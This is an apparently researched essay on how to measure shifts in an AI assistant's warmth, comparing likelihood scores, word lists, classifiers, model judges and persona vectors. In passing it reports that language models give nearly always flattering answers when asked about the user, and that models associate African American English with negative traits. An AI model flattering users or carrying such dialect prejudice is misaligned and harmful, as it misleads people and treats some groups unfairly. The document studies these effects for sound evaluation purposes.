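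The average negative log probability of a text is the sum of two terms. One measures how varied the writer's text is, and the other measures how far the writer's probabilities depart from the reference model's. When a model scores its own text, the second term is zero, so the text gets a higher average log probability. A trait score compares the text's probabilities after two speaker phrases. Familiarity should raise both, so most of this advantage should cancel, and self-scoring doesn't automatically make an assistant look warm. The larger danger is that training changes the difference between the probabilities after the two phrases.

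### How much the choice matters

Nobody seems to have published HumT or SocioT scores for the same texts under several reference models, which would be the most useful evidence. Cheng and colleagues' robustness checks varied the speaker phrases but not the model. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) ran similar checks on the earlier measure in *AnthroScore*. They removed individual pronouns and found rank correlations above 0.86 with the original scores, but computed all the scores with RoBERTa.

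The closest comparison comes from research on prejudice. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gave language models texts in African American English and in Standard American English and compared the probabilities of adjectives describing the speaker. Like SocioT, this links a text to a kind of speaker through a model's probabilities. They ran it on 12 models from five families. These are the five adjectives that each family associated most strongly with African American English, ignoring small differences in order:

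| Models | Adjectives |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The three older families produce the same five top adjectives, even though RoBERTa and T5 work differently from GPT-2. GPT-3.5 shares three of these and GPT-4 shares two. Replacing GPT-2 with another model of its generation might therefore change a trait score less than replacing it with a modern assistant. But the newer models differ in both size and training, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these matters. A list of top adjectives is also a much coarser result than a difference of 0.01 between two averages.

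Psychologists who study reading have compared many more reference models. They use surprisal, the negative log probability of a word given the words before it, to predict how long people spend reading it. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, argue that researchers shouldn't treat different models' probabilities as interchangeable. They had three models of similar size predict the endings of about 3,000 sentences that people had also completed. The probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia-160M correlated at 0.92, but the highest correlation between a model and people's answers was 0.45. Models and people agreed less on improbable words.

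A correlation of 0.92 between two reference models' log probabilities is little evidence that their trait scores agree. Cheng and colleagues plot the two log probabilities behind HumT against each other, and the texts lie along the diagonal, with HumT as the small distance from it. Suppose that texts' average log probabilities have a standard deviation of 1 under each of two reference models and correlate at 0.92. The part of one model's values that the other's don't predict then has a standard deviation of about 0.39, which is larger than almost any HumT score that Cheng and colleagues report. This disagreement cancels if it is the same after both speaker phrases, but if even a fifth of it doesn't cancel, the remainder could obscure the trait.

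### Bigger models are not always closer to people

Studies of reading give some reason to doubt that a larger, newer model would measure tone better. Early work found that better language models predicted reading times better, but later studies of English often found that, among larger models, the better ones predicted them worse. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports a similar pattern for brain scans. One explanation is that large models predict rare words much better than people do, so they give high probability to words that would surprise a reader. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) suggests a related explanation, that reading times depend heavily on simple statistics, such as how common a word or short phrase is, and powerful models capture these effects less fully.

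The pattern also depends on the text. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five sizes of model on the same Chinese data and tested them on three collections of reading times. The table shows how much each model's surprisal improved the prediction of total reading time. The collections differ in size, so only the figures within a row are comparable:

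| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Wikipedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The largest model was best for the novel and worst for the Wikipedia-style passages. A developer who tested reference models on only one kind of text could easily pick the wrong model for another kind.

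Reading times reflect how surprising a word is, whereas a trait score measures how much the word's probability changes when the speaker changes. A large model could be worse at predicting reading times but better at estimating the effect of a change of speaker, for example because it keeps track of who is speaking for longer. The reading studies are therefore a reason not to assume that a newer reference model is better, but they don't show that GPT-2 is better.

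How a text is represented also affects MAUVE, which uses a language model's internal representations to measure how closely a collection of machine-written texts resembles human writing. Kornhardt and colleagues confirmed that its usual version does not detect when random tokens replace the beginning of a text. Averaging the representations over the whole text fixes this, but the resulting score drops to its minimum after only slight corruption. MAUVE doesn't compare speaker phrases, so the specific fault doesn't carry over, but a researcher could easily choose either version without considering that choice part of the measurement.

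### "My idol said" in another decade or country

Besides their caveat about American English, Cheng and colleagues warn more broadly that their scores reflect the norms of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They suggest that others can easily adapt the method to different cultures. The computation is easy to adapt, but finding speaker phrases with the right associations would be harder, since "idol" is a routine word for a pop singer in South Korea and a term of condemnation in many religious communities. Indirect language that sounds powerless to an American might also be ordinary courtesy in Japan. Each adaptation would need to be validated with local readers.

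Hofmann and colleagues' results suggest that the associations can also be decades out of date. They compared the models' adjectives with surveys of Americans' stereotypes from 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012. Agreement was strongest for 1933, fell with each later survey and was close to chance for 2012. When they asked the same models about African Americans by name, the answers were closest to the 2012 survey. So old associations can persist in a model's probabilities even when its explicit answers resemble more recent views.

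"Rude" is in every model's top five, and rude is nearly the opposite of warm, so a kind message in African American English might get a lower warmth score than the same message in Standard American English. Nobody seems to have tested this, but researchers could do so by scoring the pairs of texts with matched meanings that Hofmann and colleagues used. The result would matter most for an assistant that adapts to its users' dialects.

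Warmth depends on what users infer, so the standard has to change when their inferences change, however carefully the software is maintained. A reference model frozen for twenty years would measure how warm a reply might have sounded on the American web of the 2010s.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a name for what these comparisons require. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains measurement invariance as the requirement that a test measure the same thing in different groups. Without it, a difference between two groups' scores may come from the test. A simple model of a warmth score is

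score = a + b × warmth + noise

where a is the intercept and b, called the loading, is how strongly the score responds to the trait. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) describes three levels of invariance, which can be applied to two reference models as follows:

| Level | What must match | What a developer could then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The overall pattern, so both scores measure warmth | Directions |
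| Metric | The loadings as well | Sizes of shifts |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

Subtracting one version's average from another's removes the intercept, so comparing shifts requires only equal loadings. This assumes that the noise has the same average for both versions. In the hospital example it doesn't, because the simple model's noise term includes a response to casual language, and training changed the amount of casual language.

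Invariance across the two versions of the assistant matters as much as invariance across reference models. A developer can test this by comparing the scores of replies from each version that people rate as equally warm. If the casual version's replies score higher than the formal version's, something other than warmth contributes to any difference between the versions' average scores.

*A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) tested whether a questionnaire works the same way in English and Chinese. An index of fit, where 1 is perfect, was 0.974 with only the factor pattern held equal, 0.971 with equal loadings and 0.964 with equal intercepts. Under a common rule of thumb, a fall of up to 0.01 at each step is acceptable, so the translation passed. However, the items on emotional responsiveness had weaker loadings in Chinese (0.75 to 0.86)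 than in English (0.84 to 0.93).

This kind of test needs several items, which a researcher can get by splitting up the likelihood score. Friend against stranger, mentor against examiner, lover against enemy and idol against dictator could each serve as one item. If the "idol" item stopped correlating with the other three under a newer reference model, the researcher would know which phrase to replace.

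### Equating and anchor sets

Exam boards face the replacement problem every year, because this year's exam may be harder than last year's. Test equating addresses this by converting scores on one form of a test to the scale of another. The easiest design has the same people take both forms. Otherwise, the board needs some common information, such as a set of shared questions called an anchor. *Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026) addresses a particularly hard case, where groups of different ability take several forms and the background information about them also differs.

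A developer who replaces the reference model can score the same texts with both the old and new models if they have kept every reply. If they have kept only the scores, the assistant's old and new versions are hard to compare because each version's replies were scored by a different reference model.

The simplest conversion matches the averages and spreads of the two reference models' scores on a shared set of texts:

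converted score = m_R + (s_R / s_Q) × (T_Q − m_Q)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the shared texts' scores under each model. The conversion lets the developer plot an old series and a new one on the same graph. But in a case like the hospital example, where R scores the old version above the new one and Q does the opposite, no conversion that preserves Q's order can make them agree. Equating assumes that both forms measure the same trait, so the developer has to check this first.

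### A procedure for repeated measurements

1. **Freeze the reference model.** Download it and record the exact version, the tokenizer, the speaker phrases, the 300-character cut and whether scores are totals or averages. "GPT-2" is not a full description, because the model comes in four sizes from about 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues describe theirs as much larger than the models used before, which doesn't fit the smallest size, since AnthroScore's version of RoBERTa has 125 million.
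2. **Archive every reply in full**, along with its prompt and the settings that produced it. Scores alone can't be converted reliably later.
3. **Build a human-rated anchor set.** Take several hundred replies from old and new versions, including warm formal ones and cold casual ones, and have people rate their warmth and formality. Have a fresh panel rate some of them again every year or two. If the ratings move while the text stays the same, either the social meaning has shifted or the panels differ.
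4. **Score the anchor set and the archive under several reference models.** GPT-2, Pythia-160M and the base version of Llama-3.1-8B would cover different sizes and dates.
5. **Report the results for each reference model separately.** Give each persona shift with its margin of error, the rank correlation between the reference models across all versions of the assistant, and the share of prompts for which they disagree about which version's reply is warmer.

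If the average shift changes sign between reference models, the developer shouldn't claim a direction from the scores alone. If the sign stays the same but the size varies, the scores support only a claim about direction.

Agreement between the reference models is stronger evidence of reliability than of validity. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 agreed on five adjectives for speakers of African American English, but all three were reproducing a prejudice. Comparing the scores with the anchor ratings is a better test of validity, though its precision is limited. With 300 rated replies, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.49. That is narrow enough to reject a useless reference model but not to choose between two similar ones.

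### The case for keeping GPT-2

GPT-2 is free to download, runs on modest hardware and will never receive an update, so anyone can repeat a measurement from 2025. *C-ReD* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-written Chinese, also uses an older model. It runs most of the likelihood-based methods it compares on GPT-J-6B, from 2021, so that differences between methods don't come from different scoring models.

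GPT-2's age is also an advantage because the model learned how friends talk before chatbot prose became common on the web. That prose includes stories in which friends and strangers alike talk like chatbots. A newer base model may have learned from it that anyone could say "That sounds really tough", which would weaken the contrast the warmth score relies on.

The objection to keeping GPT-2 is that its scores can stay perfectly repeatable while becoming less relevant. Its weights are fixed, which makes its scores reproducible but also makes its dated associations and lack of exposure to assistants' formatting permanent. Scoring takes little compute, so a developer can keep GPT-2 for the continuous series and run a newer base model beside it. The newer model should replace GPT-2 only if it agrees clearly better with the anchor ratings, and the developer should then rescore the whole archive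 with it.

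## Agreement with other automatic measures

When a likelihood score for warmth and a second automatic measure both rise after fine-tuning, their agreement is evidence that warmth increased only if the two measures tend to go wrong for different reasons. The main alternatives to the likelihood score are word lists, classifiers trained on rated text, model judges, and measures of a model's internal activations. No published study seems to have compared all four with the likelihood score on the same responses, so we mostly have to infer which errors they share from how they work.

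### Word lists

The simplest method is to count warm and cold words. *Words of Warmth* (Mohammad, 2025) contains ratings of about 26,000 English words. Some people rated how strongly they associate each word with feeling trustworthy, and others did the same for feeling sociable, on a scale from −3 to +3. Each score averages roughly eight to eleven ratings, and a word's warmth is whichever score is further from zero. "Uplifting" has 3 for sociability and 0.67 for trust, so its warmth is 3. Mohammad scores a collection of texts by subtracting the percentage of clearly cold words from the percentage of clearly warm ones.

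The word ratings are very consistent, with correlations of about 0.96 or 0.97 between random halves of the raters. But this shows only that people agree about words, and Mohammad warns against using the list to judge a single sentence.

The evidence for averaged scores comes from research on emotion. According to *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion* (2025), word lists can track changes in how positive social media posts are, correlating above 0.9 with human ratings. *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024) specifies that this accuracy requires averaging at least 100 posts. A developer with 1,500 responses has enough to average, but nobody seems to have run the same test for the warmth of assistants.

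A word-list score should be less sensitive to casual grammar than the likelihood score. Mohammad left out words that people consider emotionally neutral, probably including most articles, pronouns and contractions. If fine-tuning raised the likelihood score but not the word-list score, that would suggest the assistant had only become more casual.

The list also ignores context, so "I'm not your friend" counts as containing a warm word. It may penalise sympathetic replies, because they often name the person's trouble ("grief", "pain", "lonely").

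Both methods share some errors. Raters considered many inanimate objects moderately unsociable, so an answer about plumbing could score as cold because of its subject. Both methods also add up evidence, but Mohammad notes that one or two cold words can make a whole sentence cold. The average warmth of 3.1 million posts on X was about 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, so zero isn't neutral on this scale either.

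### Trained classifiers

To train a classifier for warmth, a developer adjusts a small language model until its predictions match people's average ratings of a set of examples. A regressor is trained the same way but predicts a number instead of a category such as "low" or "high". Either can learn from context, and can learn that one insult outweighs several compliments if the raters judged the examples that way.

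Context improved predictions when Ayesh and colleagues trained models on their rated posts about politicians and social groups. A simple model using only weighted word counts predicted the exact trust level on a seven-point scale for 30% of posts. Always giving the most common answer would have been right for 22%. BERTweet, which takes word order into account, was right for 35% and came within one level for 83%. For sociability, it was exactly right for 46% and within one level for 88%.

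These figures don't measure how well BERTweet would rate an assistant. A classifier can use anything that predicted the ratings in its training data, including the subject of a post. If most of the cold examples are about politics, it may learn to rate political text as cold, an error the likelihood score probably makes too. The posts used to test BERTweet presumably concerned the same politicians and groups as the training posts, so the test wouldn't have revealed this error. Assistants' replies are also longer and much more polite than most political posts.

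A developer could instead train a classifier on the assistant's own replies. Five ratings for each of 2,000 replies would take 10,000 judgments, a thirtieth of the number needed to rate all 60,000 responses in the Oxford warmth study the same way. The sample should include replies from before and after fine-tuning, because a classifier trained only on the old version's replies would have to rate a style that wasn't in its training data. Even then, good results aren't guaranteed, as Shi and colleagues found with the four small evaluators they trained to rate empathy.

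### Model judges

A model judge needs instructions rather than training examples. Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, used GPT-4o to rate 532 replies to scripted users who gradually disclose a mental-health problem. For each reply, GPT-4o received the user's latest message and this scale for warmth:

| Score | Meaning | Example in the prompt |
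|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neutral or professional | None |
| 1 | Mildly warm | "I hear you" |
| 2 | Clearly warm or affectionate | "I'm here for you" |
| 3 | Highly intimate or parasocial | "we'll always be together" |

("Parasocial" here means treating the exchange as a personal relationship.)

The scale suits a study of users becoming too attached to a chatbot, but it would be a poor measure of warmth in general. "Professional" is at the cold end, so a formal letter of condolence might score 0 or 1. The top score is for intimacy, which isn't the same as good intent. The scale's examples are stock phrases that friends use, so this judge and the likelihood score could both give an assistant high scores for repeating them.

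In the same request, GPT-4o labelled whether the assistant committed to an ongoing relationship and whether it accepted a role such as therapist. At the last turn, each label applied to 58% of the spoken replies and 63% of the text-only ones. The rates may match by coincidence, or because one judgment influenced the other. A developer who wants to tell traits apart should ask about each in a separate request, as Ayesh and colleagues did.

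The human validation is weaker than it first appears. Kim and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.821 between a similar judge and human raters in the Oxford study, but that judge was marking quiz answers as correct or incorrect, not rating warmth. The appendix by Ibrahim and colleagues also shows that 0.821 is an average over three pairs of raters, including the pair of humans. GPT-4o's agreement was 0.81 with one human and 0.73 with the other.

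Kim and colleagues also had two people listen to 30 of the conversations and rate the warmth of the assistant's voice. The two barely agreed on the level of warmth (0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.50 with GPT-4o's ratings of the transcripts. The sample contained only the conversations that GPT-4o had rated warmest and coldest, which probably inflated the correlation. Voice and text can differ in warmth, so a developer of a spoken assistant can't rely on text-based measures alone.

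### Length, framing and new versions

A judge may favour long replies, whereas the likelihood score is biased towards short ones. In Shi and colleagues' test, GPT-4o agreed with people far more often when one reply was short and neutral than when both were similar in length. A judge that always chose the longer reply would also have done very well on the pairs with a short reply. A developer could test whether length affects a judge by padding the neutral replies with plain, relevant advice and having both people and the judge rate them again.

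The wording of a request also affects a model's judgments. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, had three small language models write messages from warm and cold users, then asked each model which kind of user had written each message. When the request was about "the author of the following text", the answers matched the intended warmth for 62% to 81% of messages. When the user instead asked "What is your impression of me?", only 48% to 52% matched, which is about chance, because the models nearly always gave a flattering answer. Asking an assistant to judge its own reply might cause a similar problem, so presenting the reply as somebody else's text is safer.

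Changing the judge can also change the results. Ayesh and colleagues gave the same posts to GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2. The table shows how often each matched the human rating exactly, with and without examples in the prompt:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, no examples | 43% | 41% |
| Trust, with examples | 39% | 40% |
| Sociability, no examples | 44% | 31% |
| Sociability, with examples | 38% | 40% |

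With about 330 test posts, most of these differences could be due to chance, but the 13-point gap for sociability probably isn't. On that trait, the newer model did worse than the older one without examples and about equally well with them, so a prompt that works for one judge may not suit its successor. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper judge, did even worse without examples, matching people's sociability ratings only 13% of the time, half as often as a program that always gave the most common answer.

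A developer who changes judges should therefore rescore all the old replies, just as with a new reference model.

### When machine ratings can stand in for people's

Psychologists who study language face a similar choice because they need ratings for thousands of words and phrases. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) had three GPT models rate 687 English and Italian metaphors using the original human raters' instructions. The correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.20 to 0.79, depending on the model, the language and the quality rated.

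The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o's ratings could replace human ratings in research. In one experiment, people had to decide quickly whether a metaphor made sense, and they were faster with familiar ones. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings predicted response times almost as well as human ratings did. In brain recordings, GPT-4o's familiarity ratings predicted part of the brain's response, but its ratings of how easily a metaphor evokes a mental image did not, although human ratings of the same quality did.

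For Italian metaphors, GPT-4o's ratings of both qualities correlated with human ratings at 0.65. A correlation of that size was enough for one use but not for another. A developer could test warmth ratings the same way, by finding something that human ratings predict, such as whether users confide in the assistant, and checking whether the judge's ratings predict it equally well.

When Mangiaterra and colleagues used the programming interface, where they could turn off most of the randomness, ratings from two sessions correlated above 0.90, compared with 0.66 to 0.91 through the ordinary ChatGPT website. They also obtained fractional ratings by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. For "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5 gave the rating 2 a probability of 0.768, 3 a probability of 0.195 and 1 a probability of 0.037, for a weighted average of 2.158. Rating warmth this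 way would give a judge far fewer ties.

However, they caution that such ratings approximate those of an average person, perhaps from a narrow group. A judge's rating of 2.4 could mean that everyone finds a reply fairly warm, or that half find it lovely and half find it patronising.

### Measures from a model's activations

Activations are the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic published a method in 2025 for finding a pattern in them, called a persona vector, that corresponds to a trait. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a researcher needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The model writes some responses with instructions to show the trait and others with instructions not to. The persona vector is the difference between the two sets' average activations:

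v = average(warm responses) − average(cold responses)

To score a new response with activations a, the researcher multiplies the matching numbers in a and v and adds the results. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but suppose a model had only two. If the warm responses average (2, 5) and the cold ones (1, 1), then v is (1, 4). A response at (2, 4) scores 1 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 18, and one at (2, 2) scores 10, so the first is closer to the model's warm responses.

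The vector captures every consistent difference between the two sets. If the model's warm responses are also consistently more casual, the vector will include casualness, and its scores will share the likelihood score's main weakness. A developer could reduce this problem by asking for formal responses in both sets.

Length can also affect persona-vector scores. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used persona vectors to predict a chatbot's manner from its instructions, and found that shorter instructions gave more extreme scores even when the meaning was the same. It is unclear whether reply length has the same effect, but this would be worth checking before treating persona-vector scores as independent of likelihood scores.

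Several 2026 studies use such vectors to follow changes in a model's persona:

- *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction linked to a model's default assistant persona, and reports that some kinds of conversation move the model away from it.
- *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts vectors for four personas at successive stages of a model's initial training.
- *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extracts vectors for 53 traits and examines what happens when researchers strengthen one trait or two at once.

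None of these studies tests whether people find a fine-tuned assistant warmer. The pretraining study comes closest to comparing versions, but it extracts a new vector at each stage, which would be a form of self-scoring if used to measure a persona shift. Keeping the old vector doesn't fully solve the problem, because training can change what the activations represent. A developer can avoid both problems by giving every reply to one frozen open model and using that model's activations, much as GPT-2 scores every reply.

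Much of the checking also relies on model judges. In the pretraining study, GPT-4.1-mini rates how strongly responses express each persona, and its reported agreement with people is high. If a persona vector's scores agree with the judge's, some of that agreement may reflect cues that people would ignore.

### Probes for warmth

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a trait from a model's activations. Deas and McKeown had language models write messages as users with traits such as "friendly and meticulous", about 275,000 per model, and trained probes on these messages. At the best layers, the warmth probes reached F1 scores between 75 and 90. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.

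Four people also compared pairs of messages and chose the warmer one. Their choices matched the intended warmth well, with a kappa of 0.75. This agreement validates the training examples more than the probes, because the people didn't check the probes' scores.

The probes also measure the impression made by a user rather than by an assistant. In the messages from one model, "you" was more common among the cold users, as in "can you actually keep up?", but in the texts that Cheng and colleagues scored, it was more common at the warm end. Complaints to a chatbot and advice from one use "you" very differently, so a probe trained on one could easily misjudge the other.

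### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose that a likelihood score and a second measure each correlate at 0.5 with warmth and at 0.6 with informality, that warmth and informality are unrelated, and that the measures have no other errors in common. The correlation between the two measures is then

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.61

More than half of it comes from informality. Even if neither measure responded to warmth at all, they would still correlate at 0.36.

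Dialect could produce false agreement in the same way. In Deas and McKeown's study, probes gave texts in African American English lower warmth scores than versions of the same texts in mainstream English. GPT-2's associations suggest that a likelihood score might do the same. Both measures would then score a kind message as cold, and a developer who trusted their agreement would be more confident in a biased result.

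Human ratings can reveal whether two automatic measures share errors. If their errors are independent, the measures should correlate only as much as their separate correlations with warmth predict. Suppose the likelihood score correlates with human ratings at 0.4 and a judge does at 0.7. If the ratings were perfectly reliable, the two measures should correlate at 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. With a more realistic reliability of 0.81, the expected correlation is 0.28 / 0.81 ≈ 0.35. A correlation of 0.55 would mean that the measures also share something other than the warmth people perceive.

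Agreement is most convincing when two measures have opposite biases. If a judge favours long replies and the likelihood score favours short ones, length can't easily explain why both give the new version of an assistant a higher warmth score. When the measures disagree, a developer can ask people to rate the replies with the largest disagreements to find out which measure is wrong and why. Those replies aren't typical, though, so estimating overall accuracy still requires a random sample.

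A model's behaviour can provide more independent evidence than another rating of its tone. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measures traits with a judge's rating from 0 to 100, a persona-vector score, and the model's choices in games. In the Dictator Game, for instance, the model decides how much money to share with another player. GPT-4.1-mini extracts the amount from the response, but reading "$40" leaves much less room for error than rating how generous a response sounds. Warmth is harder to test this way because it depends on what users infer, so people's ratings remain the best check.

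### The five methods compared

"Human labels" in this table are the ratings needed to produce a score. Every method needs further ratings to validate it. The last column covers only claims about an assistant's own manner. No method has yet been shown to support the size or specificity claim.

| Method | Cost | Human labels | Stability over time | Strongest human validation | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
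| Likelihood score | Low: a free model and one graphics processor | None | Repeatable with a frozen model, but its associations age | Ibrahim and colleagues report that people found the fine-tuned models warmer, as the score did | Direction |
| Word list | Very low, but Mohammad allows free use only for research and education | Already collected | The list is fixed, but the associations of words change | Very consistent ratings of words; correlations above 0.9 for trends in emotion, not warmth | None yet |
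| Trained classifier | High at first, then low | Often thousands | Repeatable if frozen, but may fail on a new style | Within one level of human ratings for 83% of posts on trust and 88% on sociability | None yet |
| Model judge | A fee or computing time for each reply | None | Above 0.90 between sessions in the metaphor study, but a new version can change the ratings | Matched people's order for empathy in 57% of similar-length pairs and 99% of pairs with a short neutral reply (GPT-4o) | Ranking, for empathy, when replies differ greatly; length may have helped |
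| Activation measure | Moderate: requires access to a model's internals | None for persona vectors; probes can use generated examples | Repeatable with a frozen model, but not directly comparable across models | People's choices matched the intended warmth of the probes' training messages (kappa 0.75) | None yet |
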